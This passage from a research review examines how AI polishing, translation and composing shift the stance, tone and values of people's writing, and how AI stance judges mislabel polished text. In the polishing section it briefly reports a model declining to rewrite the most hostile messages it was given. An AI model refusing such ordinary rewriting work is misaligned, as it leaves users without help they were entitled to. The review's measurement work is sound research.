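They found something similar in a feature of the social network X that uses the chatbot Grok to explain posts. Grok's explanations supported posts against abortion more often than posts for it, by 24 percentage points. The team traced this to a single guideline about "challenging mainstream narratives"; without it, the difference was not statistically significant. This feature adds context to posts rather than revising them, but a writing tool could have similar hidden instructions, and tests of the underlying model alone would miss their effect.

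Tsirtsis and colleagues also built a mathematical model of how biased edits could spread through a social network. Each person starts with an opinion between 0 and 1. At every step, their new opinion is a weighted average of that starting opinion (weight λ) and the AI-edited opinions of the people who influence them (weight 1 − λ). In the simplest version, the AI moves an opinion x part of the way toward a fixed position ν, changing it to mx + (1 − m)ν. If everyone has the same λ and influence is evenly balanced, the long-run shift in average opinion is the AI's immediate shift multiplied by (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)). With λ = 0.3 and m = 0.8, this factor is 0.7 / 0.44, or about 1.6, so edits that initially moved the average by 2 points would eventually move it by 3.2. In simulations on real social networks, with AI editing the posts of 60 percent of users, the long-run shift was up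 to 8.9 times the immediate one. These results depend on readers taking edited posts at face value and continuing to adjust their opinions to them. The team suggests a large user study to measure the real effect.

### Stronger versions of the author's own view

In their experiment with British writers, Röttger and colleagues found that AI help made people seem more opinionated. To readers who didn't know AI might be involved, the writers seemed 4.5 points (out of 100) more extreme, 7.8 points more confident and 0.8 points less open to changing their minds in the AI versions than in their own paragraphs. The comparison includes the writers' edits and leaves out AI versions that they liked less than their own, so it covers text that people might publish.

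Most writers said they would not want AI to make their views seem more extreme. Even so, they preferred the AI paragraph in 63 percent of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. Some of the change may therefore make the text more accurate, because the writers hold firm views but write about them hesitantly. The experiment can't show how much, because it compares the AI text with the writers' own paragraphs, which may understate their views.

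Asking the model to preserve the writer's stance made little difference. In a follow-up in which models worked from bullet points, the AI versions made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. Adding a 113-word instruction to preserve their stance reduced this to 6.2 points, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.08). Generating several paragraphs and using a trained scoring model to choose the one closest to the writer's stance reduced the effect to 3.4 points. But writers then preferred the AI version in only 48.8 percent of cases, down from 58.9 percent, perhaps because the chosen paragraphs also sounded less clear and confident.

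AI help also made writers more alike in how confident they seemed. Writers whose own paragraphs ranked at the 10th percentile for confidence gained 18.3 points, while those at the 90th percentile gained 2.6. Part of this gap is expected, because readers happened to underrate some of the lowest-rated paragraphs. But the standard deviation of the ratings also fell, from 24.1 to 20.5.

Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, also found that text generated from a moderate position often comes across as extreme.

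### Which tasks and models produce which change

The studies differ in how much of the position the writer supplied. In the essay experiment, people could give the chatbot the question without saying what they thought, whereas Röttger and colleagues always gave the model the author's position and asked for an opinion paragraph. A model given only a question may well produce a balanced overview, but it is less likely to include the other side when given a position and asked to argue for it.

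The measures also differ, and each can miss what another detects. Suppose one post scores 0.7 and another 0.3. If a model strengthens both views, to 0.8 and 0.2, the biases are +0.1 and −0.1, which average to zero. If it instead moves both posts toward "in favor", to 0.8 and 0.4, the average bias is +0.1, but the first post seems more extreme and the second less so, and the average change in extremity is zero. The same model could have both effects, but the average bias that Tsirtsis and colleagues report can't detect a general strengthening of views, and the average extremity that Röttger and colleagues report can't detect a general move to one side.

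The three stance labels in the essay experiment would not capture a third kind of change, because an essay can become much more forceful and still be labeled "for".

How much a model changes a text also depends on the task. Grammar correction alone had the smallest effects on the student essays, and models in the British experiment distorted less when they had a full paragraph to work from. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested both improving tweets and turning arguments into posts on only one topic, abortion. Gemma 3 12B reversed the stance of 16.6 percent of the "against" tweets it improved and 43.5 percent of the "against" arguments it turned into posts. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 5.6 and 18.6 percent. The source texts may account for part of the difference between the tasks, since a single sentence taken from a web page gives a model less context than a complete tweet.

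Models differ more in how far they shift a text than in which direction. In the British experiment, no two of the three models had significant effects in opposite directions on any measure. But the share of tweets against feminism whose stance was reversed ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to 61 percent for Gemma 3 12B. A low reversal rate on one topic doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. On gun control, gpt-oss-20b reversed 37 percent of opposing arguments, more than Gemma did. Larger models also did not always preserve stance better. Qwen3 32B reversed 36 percent of the tweets against feminism, compared with 30 percent for the smaller Qwen3 8B.

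### Tone, arguments and values

A revision can preserve a text's stance but change its reasons or tone. In the essay experiment, people who wrote without AI argued more from personal experience, while heavy AI users relied more on statistics and expert opinion. Van Nuenen found a related change in rewritten personal stories, which had fewer words linking causes to effects and more abstract language.

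Polishing can also remove anger. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, asked four models to polish short messages that people had rated for qualities such as hostility and politeness. They then tested how well a classifier trained on human text could still rank the messages by these qualities. After Llama 3.1 8B polished the messages, the classifier's ability to rank them by hostility fell to 42 percent of its original level, and by politeness to 67 percent. Its ability to identify topic and positive or negative sentiment barely changed.

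Retraining the classifier on polished messages recovered only 39 percent of what it had lost on hostility. The rest may be unrecoverable, because polishing had made mild and furious messages almost identical. Llama declined to rewrite 7.5 percent of the messages in the hostility test, nearly all of them among the most hostile.

People often use angry language to show that they consider something morally wrong, so hostility can reflect their values even though it isn't a value itself. If a chatbot changes "this toll is a disgrace" to "this toll raises concerns" in a letter, readers can still tell that the author opposes the toll, but not how seriously the author takes the issue.

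The effect was smaller with Qwen3 14B, which changed only 10 percent of the words under the same request. The classifier kept at least 94 percent of its ability to rank messages on each of the social qualities. Across the models and prompts that Chen and Chen tested, the classifier lost its ability to rank messages on hostility and politeness roughly in proportion to the share of words changed.

Other studies have also found that AI help makes writing more civil. Readers in Röttger and colleagues' study saw less anger and more hope in the AI paragraphs. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) reports that online political comments became more civil but more slanted after ChatGPT's release.

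Results for emotional language in general are mixed. In the revised student essays, words with positive associations became 37 to 54 percent more common, but words with negative associations also increased, by 24 to 38 percent. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how models rewrite arguments, found that sentiment became much more positive in a set of short German texts and less positive in all the English ones. So an analyst can't assume that revision always makes an argument sound more favorable.

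Some AI rewriting leaves meaning largely intact. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), researchers told models to rewrite claims without changing their meaning. Human annotators agreed that the meaning rarely changed, but disagreed about in which claims it had.

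## Translation and polishing by non-native writers of English

Abdulhai and colleagues recruited only native English speakers for their essay experiment, but people who write in a second language have a stronger reason to use AI. It can save a Korean biologist the cost of a copy-editor, or a rejection for poor English. That fits Holzwarth and colleagues' estimates of AI use in biomedical papers from 2025, 28 percent for the UK and 85 percent for South Korea. *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, an earlier version of Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), reports a similar pattern in abstracts from the first half of 2024. Its lower bound on the share of abstracts written with AI was 4 percent or less for the UK and Australia and above 15 percent for China, South Korea and Taiwan. Part of that gap may arise because native speakers are better at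 deleting the words that suggest AI use.

If a model changes what texts express, it will therefore affect some countries more than others. In the toll example, suppose a chatbot turns a tenth of the objections it revises into neutral statements, and that 28 percent of native speakers and 85 percent of other residents use it. Out of 100 objections from each group, about 3 from native speakers and 8 or 9 from the others would become neutral. The second group would seem more moderate even if both groups held the same opinions. Its members may also be less likely to notice that "I have some reservations" is weaker than what they meant.

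### Translating, polishing and composing from notes

A non-native writer can give the model a draft in another language, a draft in English, or only notes. The less complete the draft, the more the model has to decide.

| Route | Ordinary correction | What else can change |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a draft | Supplying the articles, tenses and word order that English requires | Hedging, politeness, cultural references, and stance if the model misreads a negation |
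| Polishing English prose | Changing "I am against to the toll" to "I am against the toll" | Directness, politeness, hedging and strength of claim |
| Composing from notes | Very little, because the notes contain few full sentences | All of the above, plus the choice of arguments, and the position itself if the notes leave it out |

Translation can change the strength of a claim even when every word seems right. In Turkish, the verb ending *-miş* can show that the speaker only heard or inferred something. A resident might write that the toll has apparently reduced traffic, with only this ending to convey "apparently". The translation "the toll has reduced traffic" would then present hearsay or inference as fact.

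It can be hard to tell whether polishing has corrected a text or changed what it says. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) cites a study that found hedges, such as "might", to be more common in English texts about educational research than in Malay ones. A model that adds "might" to a Malay author's sentence could be adapting it to English convention or weakening the claim, and only the author knows which.

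When a writer supplies notes, the model determines how strong the argument is. It could turn "Toll, night nurses, no bus after ten" into a demand to scrap the toll or a polite request for an exemption.

### Evidence on translation

Some translation errors reverse the meaning of a sentence. *XNLIeu* (2024) studied sentence pairs that had been machine-translated into Basque. In each original pair, the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. One error turned "No, I live off campus" into "I don't live off campus". The most common kind of error removed the logical relationship, for example by making a contradiction neutral. Professional translators corrected these errors when they edited the output. The study examined logical relationships, not stance, but the same errors could make an objection to a toll neutral or turn it into support.

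Moral content seems to survive translation by a recent model fairly well. In *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, Skórski (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate 51,744 English posts from Reddit and Twitter into Polish. People had labeled the posts for five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Skórski trained classifiers on each language and compared how well they ranked posts that express a concern above posts that don't. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the Reddit posts, care scored 0.850 in English and 0.843 in Polish. The largest gap was for authority, which scored 0.801 in English and 0.785 in Polish.

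This shows that the moral concern can still be identified from the Polish text, but not that the Polish expresses it as strongly. The Polish classifier learned from translated posts, so its scores could have stayed the same even if Claude had softened every post by the same amount. The labels also came from the English originals, and no Polish speaker labeled the translations. Non-native writers usually need translation into English, and few would give a model Skórski's detailed instructions to preserve tone.

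*Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) similarly found no statistically significant effect of translation on how similar the morals drawn from stories were.

Studies of tone have found more change. *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation* (Comstock, Sharma and Belov, 2025) compared English versions of three Russian novels. Google Translate used a narrower range of words for belief and doubt than human translators, which could blur the difference between a strong suspicion and a mild one. Chatbots may behave differently from Google Translate, however.

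*Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (Castaldo, Monti and Castilho, 2026) compares English translations of Italian science fiction by a language model and an older type of neural translation system. Both translations contained more emotional words than the originals. Part of that increase could come from the word list used to count them, which was developed for English and later adapted to Italian. Comparing the two English versions with each other avoids this problem. The language model used more words associated with trust, surprise and anticipation than the older system did, though the differences were modest.

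For political texts, the evidence is mostly indirect. Lerner and Yvon (2025), in *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, had models translate European Parliament speeches between 21 languages. The translations were closer to the official ones for majority parties of the left and right than for outsider parties. This measures translation quality, so it doesn't show that the political position of any speech changed. But if models make more errors with outsider parties, they are more likely to distort those parties' positions. *We're Cooked!* (2026) cites an experiment by Levit and colleagues that tested for political bias. They found a left-wing bias in Hebrew-to-English translation and a right-wing bias in the other direction, but the effect was inconsistent across models.

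### Evidence on polishing and composing

Much of the research on non-native writers has tested only style. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared 2.47 million papers by authors with Chinese names at Chinese institutions with 331,000 by authors with English names at American and British ones. In 2024, the Chinese group's abstracts shifted toward longer words and shorter sentences relative to the other group's. ChatGPT produced the same changes when the team had it polish 1,000 abstracts that Chinese authors had written in 2020. Polishing changed native speakers' abstracts in the same direction and left much of the difference between the groups in place. These measures don't show whether the claims became stronger or weaker. *AI Meets Academic Writing*, a study of English learners who revised their papers with ChatGPT, likewise covers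 only accuracy and variety of vocabulary.

Existing tests of politeness and strength of claim don't focus on non-native writers. In Chen and Chen's experiment, a classifier rated the rudest fifth of requests 0.70 standard deviations more polite after Llama 3.1 8B polished them. Rewording alone doesn't seem to cause this. When the researchers used an older system to translate messages into German and back, 21 percent of the words changed, but for every social quality the classifier kept at least 89 percent of its ability to rank messages.

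Chen and Chen also simulated a moderator looking for the most hostile messages when half of all senders polish their messages. The moderator found 73 percent of the hostile senders who wrote unaided and 6 percent of those who polished. If non-native speakers polish more often than native speakers, the same anger will be less visible in their messages.

How much a model weakens an author's claims depends on what the author asks for. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang et al., 2026) tested models on 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. When asked to polish, no model added more qualifications unsupported by the source paragraph than the original authors had. Models weakened or narrowed 3 to 11 percent of the authors' claims when polishing, but 14 to 33 percent under three prompts that asked for a paragraph able to withstand peer review. An author who wants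 only better English, but asks for a paragraph that will satisfy reviewers, may therefore get weaker claims too. This isn't always harmful, since two PhD students who checked the claims GPT-6 Astra had retracted found that most had been overstated.

Liao and colleagues also had models write paragraphs from a list of a paper's methods and results, which is similar to writing from notes. In discussion paragraphs, GPT-6 Astra added 0.98 unsupported qualifications per 100 words, while none of the other 11 models added more than 0.22. The choice of model can therefore affect how cautious or confident a text sounds, even when the notes are the same. *Stance in AI and student essays* found that ChatGPT's essays contained significantly fewer expressions of certainty, doubt and attitude than British students' essays on the same topics, but these counts don't show which side an essay takes.

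### AI suggestions in Indian and American essays

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested whether a model moves one culture's writing toward another's. They asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short texts in English: one each about a favorite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. A random group in each country saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed, which they could accept or ignore. This is closer to composing than to polishing, because the model suggests what to write next.

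AI suggestions supplied about 53 percent of the Indian participants' text and 42 percent of the Americans'. The average similarity score between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it. To see which group had moved, the researchers compared each group's AI-assisted essays with the other group's unassisted ones. Indian essays moved toward American ones more than the reverse, though both effects were small (0.22 and 0.12 standard deviations).

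A classifier identified the writer's country for 90.6 percent of texts written without AI and 83.5 percent of those written with it. For the emails, which rarely mention food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent, so cultural references can't explain the whole effect. Corrected grammar probably can't either, since AI reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

The study's statistical tests overstate its certainty because they treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent, although only 118 people wrote them. The content changed less clearly than the style. Indian participants chose an Indian public figure in 13 of 24 essays without AI and 16 of 36 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, AI-assisted essays about Diwali mentioned lights, sweets and family gatherings where unassisted ones described worship and specific customs. If the same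 happened in thousands of essays, religious tradition would become less visible in them, even if it mattered just as much to the writers. But Agarwal and colleagues didn't label the values or stances in the essays, so their experiment establishes a change in style and only suggests a change in expressed values.

### Country and field baselines

Estimates of AI use can also be less accurate for some countries than for others. Analysts who use the mixture estimator often apply the same reference samples to authors in every country. Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, tested the effect of this choice using English-language journal abstracts.

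Wu and Yao sorted papers by country and field. Their 18 countries or groups of countries and 13 fields gave 234 combinations, and they drew up to 2,000 papers from 2020 for each. GPT-4o-mini condensed each abstract into an outline, then expanded the outline back into an abstract. Wu and Yao used the original and rewritten abstracts to build one pooled benchmark for all authors and a specific benchmark for each of the 234 combinations.

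As a placebo test, they first applied both kinds of benchmark to papers from 2021. ChatGPT didn't exist yet, so any differences between groups must come from something other than its use. With the pooled benchmark, the average estimate was 4.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points across groups. Estimates were 0 to 1 percent for Russia but 9 percent for the United States and other English-dominant countries. By field, they were below 1 percent for mathematics and physics but reached 17 percent for economics and management and for the arts, humanities and education. The group-specific benchmarks gave a similar average but reduced the standard deviation to 1.6 points.

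In the one-word example, where the word appears in 1 percent of human sentences and 5 percent of AI ones, a pooled baseline can make the estimated AI share too high or too low for a given country. If authors in one country learned to use the word at school and put it in 1.4 percent of their sentences, the estimated AI share is 0.4 / 4, or 10 percent, even if none of them uses AI. In a country where the human rate is 0.8 percent and the true AI share is 20 percent, the word appears in 1.64 percent of sentences, and the estimate is only 16 percent.

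Wu and Yao mostly found that this makes native writers, rather than non-native writers, look like heavier AI users than they are. In papers from 2025, the pooled benchmark overestimated AI use most in the United States, the UK and other English-dominant countries. It overestimated AI use less in China and in northern and central Europe, and underestimated it in Russia, Brazil, Japan and Eastern Europe. Perhaps the words chatbots use often, such as "notably" and "alongside", were already more common among fluent writers. The pooled benchmark would then make the gap between the United States and Japan look smaller than it is.

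Wu and Yao report the 2025 differences as log ratios from which they subtracted the average. A score of zero therefore means a country's bias is average, not that it has none, and the scores don't translate into corrected percentages. The 2021 test was also fairly easy for the specific benchmarks, which came from the same groups' papers only a year earlier. By 2025, human writing could have changed more in some countries than in others.

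### Detector bias against non-native writers

Concern about detectors dates largely from a 2023 paper by Weixin Liang and colleagues, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. The detectors of the time wrongly flagged more than half of a small set of essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, but very few essays by American eighth-graders. Many of these detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI. *Style over Substance?* (2026) describes non-native academic writing as having a narrower vocabulary and repeating conventional phrases more, which would make it more predictable. This may be why those detectors were biased against non-native writers, while Wu and Yao's word counts mostly overestimated AI use among native ones.

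The 2023 error rates shouldn't be applied to current detectors. Visokay and colleagues tried a newer commercial detector on 20,100 old web pages and found two false positives. If at least 5 percent of those pages were in non-native English, the false positive rate for such pages was at most 0.2 percent. But web pages are often longer and more carefully edited than students' essays, and the open detector in the same study did far worse on bilingual pages than on English-only ones. A detector with a low average error rate can therefore still treat a particular group unfairly. A school would need to know the false positive rate on essays that non-native students wrote before ChatGPT.

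### A comparison that would isolate drift

To find out what a language model adds, researchers could give the same drafts to a human editor, an older translation system and a language model. In the toll example, Turkish speakers could each write one letter in Turkish and another in English, without AI. A professional translator, an older neural system and a language model would translate the Turkish letters. A copy-editor and a language model would polish the English letters, and the older system would translate the English letters into Turkish and back, as in Chen and Chen's control.

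Turkish readers would label the stance of the Turkish letters, and English readers would label all the English versions without knowing who or what produced them. Some bilingual readers should label both. In *Myanmar XNLI* (2025), bilingual annotators relabeled the same examples in English and Burmese, and even in English they matched the original labels only about 71 percent of the time. Without measuring how often readers disagree within one language, a researcher could mistake ordinary disagreement for an effect of translation.

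Suppose Turkish readers label 200 letters as opposed to the toll, and English readers label 12 of the human translations as neutral, 16 of the older system's and 26 of the language model's. The 6 percent of human translations labeled neutral reflect the effect of translation in general or disagreement between readers. The older system adds 2 percentage points, and the language model adds 5 more. With 200 letters, the margin of error on that 5-point difference would be about 6 points, so the researchers would need around 800 opposing letters to establish it.

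Readers should also rate politeness, certainty and expressed values. Finally, the writers should say which versions they would send, first after reading only the English and then after a bilingual reader explains any differences to them in Turkish. If they reject more versions the second time, some changes would otherwise reach print without the writers noticing them.

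## Errors of stance classifiers and AI judges

Programs assigned many of the stance labels behind the findings on AI revision. GPT-4o labeled the essays about money and happiness, and five classifiers scored the posts in Tsirtsis and colleagues' experiments. If a program mislabels polished text more often than ordinary text, its labels can show a change in stance even when the revision preserved every author's position.

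### How programs assign labels

The simplest method is a dictionary, a fixed list of words that a program counts. A list for opposition to a road toll might include "unfair" and "disgrace". The method fails when polishing replaces the listed words. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, had three language models rewrite texts by people who had answered questionnaires about their moral values. In the originals, people who cared more about purity used more words about sanctity. In the rewrites, that link was no longer statistically significant, although the link between purity and religious words remained significant. Some of the links that lost significance had barely weakened. For example, the correlation between valuing loyalty and using words about friends fell only from 0.075 to 0.060.

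A trained classifier can detect patterns that no word list contains. But if all its training examples predate ChatGPT, few of them will express anger in polished prose.

Embedding similarity methods label a text by its distance from typical "for" and "against" texts, but that distance reflects topic and wording as well as position. Sourati and colleagues found that 87 percent of similarity scores between original texts and their rewrites were above 0.95, yet classifiers were clearly worse at identifying the writer's political party from the rewrites.

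An AI judge's labels depend on which model the researcher picks. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 18 models to repeat 37 labeling tasks from 21 published studies, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the labels. Even the most capable models led to the wrong statistical conclusion for about 31 percent of the hypotheses, most often by missing a real effect. Prompt wording accounted for less than 1 percent of the explained variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion, so careful prompting offers little protection.

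### Errors that depend on who wrote the text

Suppose 30 percent of the letters about a toll oppose it. An AI judge misreads 5 percent of the opposing letters as neutral if a person wrote them unaided, and 15 percent if a chatbot polished them. With no AI use, these errors add 0.30 × 5 = 1.5 percentage points to the neutral share. If chatbots polish 20 percent of the opposing letters, the errors add 0.30 × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15) = 2.1 points. The measured neutral share rises by 0.6 points, even though the stances in the letters are the same.

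The false rise equals the share of opposing letters, times α, times the gap between the two error rates. It therefore grows with AI use, and would reach 1.5 points if chatbots polished half of the letters. If the judge instead read every letter correctly, but chatbots turned a tenth of the objections they polished into neutral statements, there would be a real change of exactly the same size.

Error rates that are the same for all texts do less damage, because they can't create a trend when stances stay the same, but they still make real differences look smaller. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, give the example of a classifier that finds half of the sentences expressing a value and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. A real difference of 8 percentage points between two groups of texts then shows up as (0.50 − 0.05) × 8, or 3.6 points.

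Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, since the judge in the toll example still labels about 98 percent of the letters correctly. An average error of zero doesn't rule the problem out either. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) works through a case with two groups of equal size, where a model's scores are too high by δ/2 for one group and too low by δ/2 for the other. The errors cancel overall, but the estimated difference between the groups is off by δ.

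The best evidence that real classifiers behave this way comes from Sourati and colleagues. They trained classifiers on the original texts and applied them to the rewrites. The table shows the F1 score, which balances missed labels against false ones and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Trait of the author | Original texts | AI rewrites | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 |
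| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 |

On the rewrites, the classifiers lost about half of their advantage over guessing when predicting authors' moral values and about two-fifths when predicting their party. The new errors were skewed toward predicting that authors had strong moral concerns and that Republicans were Democrats.

These labels describe the authors, however, and nobody relabeled the rewrites. If a model had removed everything Republican from a text, a classifier that stopped labeling it Republican would be correct. Chen and Chen's retraining test recovered only part of the loss on hostility, which suggests both that rewriting changes what texts express and that classifiers make errors on the rewritten texts.

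Polishing could also change an AI judge's errors by making text more complex. Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025), in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, sorted posts from a debate website by complexity, measured by word and sentence length, then asked five models for each post's stance. Most of the models were less likely to recognize opposition to marijuana in simple posts than in complex ones, by up to 40 percentage points for Mistral. On Barack Obama, three of the models tended to label complex posts as favorable. An analyst therefore can't assume that the error is always in the same direction. The samples were small and the models are old (the newest OpenAI model was GPT-3.5), so the size of the effect may be different for current judges.

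The same doubt applies to the rise in neutral essays that Abdulhai and colleagues reported, because GPT-4o labeled the essays. Suppose 20 percent of the essays in each group were truly neutral. If GPT-4o labeled every unassisted essay correctly but misread 17 percent of the non-neutral AI-assisted essays as neutral, those errors alone would produce the 68.9 percent increase. If 40 percent were truly neutral, it would have had to misread 46 percent, which is much less plausible.

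### Do AI judges favor AI prose?

AI judges often rate AI text more highly than people do. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), human readers found little difference in quality between human and AI stories. An AI judge, which wasn't told who wrote each story, strongly favored the AI stories and gave all of them perfect scores on several measures, including originality. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) cites earlier findings that AI judges prefer AI text to human text and longer answers to shorter ones.

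Formatting can have a similar effect. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that four of five AI judges chose answers with headings and bullet points 17 to 40 percentage points more often than human readers did. But the comparison used only 30 pairs of answers and two readers, one of whom was the paper's first author.

AI judges don't always prefer AI-written text. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), AI judges rated how relevant documents were to a search and scored AI-rewritten documents no higher than the originals. The preference may depend on what the judge is asked. Relevance and stance depend mostly on content, whereas originality and readability depend more on the prose. A judge deciding whether a letter opposes the toll may therefore be less prone to this preference than one scoring how persuasive or well reasoned the letter is. None of these studies tested stance labels.

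### Separating changed text from misread text

Liu and colleagues studied what happens when the same model writes a text and then reads it. They gave the model a proposition and one of five stances, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and asked for an argument of up to 100 words. The model then read the argument, with no record of the first exchange, and chose one of the five stances. They repeated this 100 times for each stance on 112 debate topics, such as "We should increase fuel tax".

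None of the nine models tested recovered the original stance more than 70 percent of the time on average, though guessing would give only 20 percent. Most of the drift was in the strength of the stance. The third column of the table merges the five labels into for, neutral and against.

| Model | Exact stance recovered | Recovered with three labels | Neutral recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44% | 68% | 31% |
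| GPT-4o-mini | 57% | 84% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 95% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59% | 92% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4, told to check its work and given more reasoning | 78% | 91% | 61% |

GPT-5.4 correctly labeled "agree" arguments only 15 percent of the time, usually choosing "agree strongly" instead. Extra reasoning and an instruction to review each answer as an impartial third party raised that to 72 percent, but made the model worse at identifying neutral arguments. Changes to the prompt, such as shuffling the answer options and giving examples, barely helped GPT-4o-mini.

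GPT-5.4 turned 30 percent of neutral starting points into opinions and almost never turned opinions into neutral positions. A study that used it for both stages would make public debate look more polarized than it is, the opposite of the false moderation in the toll example.

To find out where the drift arose, Liu and colleagues had nine people label the stance of 100 arguments GPT-5.4 wrote about the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned". If most readers chose a different stance from the one the model was told to express, the text itself had drifted. If GPT-5.4's label differed from the majority's, the model had misclassified the text. Some arguments drifted at both stages.

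| Intended stance (20 arguments each) | Text drifted | GPT-5.4 misread it |
|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 0 | 0 |
| Agree | 20 | 19 |
| Neutral | 5 | 13 |
| Disagree | 0 | 20 |
| Disagree strongly | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 26 | 53 |

Misreading was twice as common as drift in the text. All 20 "disagree" arguments read as "disagree" to people and "disagree strongly" to GPT-5.4, an error that would vanish with three labels. The 13 misread neutral arguments are more serious, since most would probably count as opinions on any scale. The task was hard but not hopeless for people, whose individual labels matched the majority 74 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for GPT-5.4. (The human figure is slightly flattering, because each reader's own vote counts toward the majority.)

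The 26 cases of drift in the text are weak evidence about other topics. In 20 of them, GPT-5.4 failed to argue mildly for abandoning AI and wrote instead that AI "should not be abandoned" but needs careful use. Across all 112 propositions, only 8 percent of its "agree" trials ended on the opposite side. The experiment also included no human-written arguments, so it can't show whether GPT-5.4 misreads AI text more often than human text.

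Applying the same comparison to pairs of letters would fill that gap. Suppose people label 300 original letters as opposing the toll, but the AI judge labels 15 of them neutral. After a chatbot polishes all 300, people label 12 neutral and the judge labels 42 neutral. The judge's count has risen by 27. Changes in the letters account for 12 of these, and a change in the judge's errors accounts for the other 15.

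### Correcting the labels with a hand-labeled sample

Researchers can have people label a random sample of the texts and use those labels to correct the program's labels for the rest. The formula that corrects an AI detector's count also works for a stance classifier, provided the error rates are right for each group of texts. Using one pair of rates for every group can make the estimates less accurate. When Yeste and Rosso used a single pair to compare party manifestos with news articles, a real difference of 10.2 points in one value came out as 30.4 points, because the classifier made different errors in the two kinds of text.

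Two newer methods avoid estimating the error rates. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, and Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, both start from the program's labels and add the average error that people find in the sample. Egami and colleagues call their version design-based supervised learning. In its simplest form, each text gets the corrected value

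program's label + (reader's label − program's label) / π,

where π is the probability that the researchers picked the text for hand-labeling. Texts outside the sample keep the program's label.

Suppose a detector sorts 10,000 toll letters into 8,000 that look human and 2,000 that look AI-polished. The AI judge makes the errors described above and labels 2,210 letters neutral when only 2,000 are. Researchers draw 200 letters at random from each group, and readers find 3 objections misread as neutral in the human-looking sample and 9 in the AI-looking one. Each sampled letter represents 40 letters in the first group and 10 in the second, so the correction subtracts 3 × 40 + 9 × 10 = 210 from the neutral count, which gives the true count of 2,000.

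The detector's mistakes don't bias this result because it only determines how likely each letter is to be sampled, and the researchers know that probability. Dividing the letters into the two groups ensures the sample includes enough AI-looking ones.

Egami and colleagues prove that the corrected estimate approaches the true value as the hand-labeled sample grows, and that its confidence intervals are valid, even if the program is heavily biased or its errors differ between groups. The proof assumes that researchers draw the sample from the corpus they are studying, give every text some chance of selection, and label the sample accurately. In one test, a model labeled posts for misinformation with 78 percent accuracy. Its uncorrected estimates of the share of misinformation were off by 9 percentage points, and their 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true share less than 1 percent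 of the time. Correcting the estimates with 100 hand labels removed the bias, and the intervals then contained the true share 96 percent of the time.

This correction makes estimates less precise. In the toll example, the corrected neutral share has a margin of error of about 1.4 points with 400 hand labels, compared with 4.5 points from the hand labels alone. The corrected margin is still more than twice the false rise of 0.6 points, and reducing the margin to 0.6 points would take about 2,000 hand labels. In replications by Baumann and colleagues, corrections of this kind brought false positives down to the expected rate but raised the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points.

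Some refinements make better use of the time people spend labeling texts. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) uses the model's stated confidence to decide which texts people should label. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) keeps the model's probability for each label instead of only the most likely label. *PPI++* (2023) adjusts how much weight the model's labels receive, because poor labels can make the corrected interval wider than one from the hand labels alone.

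*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes replacing hand labels with three or more imperfect measurements of each text. This is risky for polished prose because several AI judges may misread it in the same way, and comparing their labels would not reveal the shared error.

### Labels for values

People agree less about values than these corrections require. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, pairs of annotators chose the main value in each of 1,000 short Russian texts from a list of ten, and agreed 62.4 percent of the time. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.58. Those texts were probably easier to label than real letters, since two language models had already agreed on a label for each. For the news articles and manifestos that Yeste and Rosso used, a similar measure was 0.49 before curators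 reviewed the labels, and as low as 0.34 in one language.

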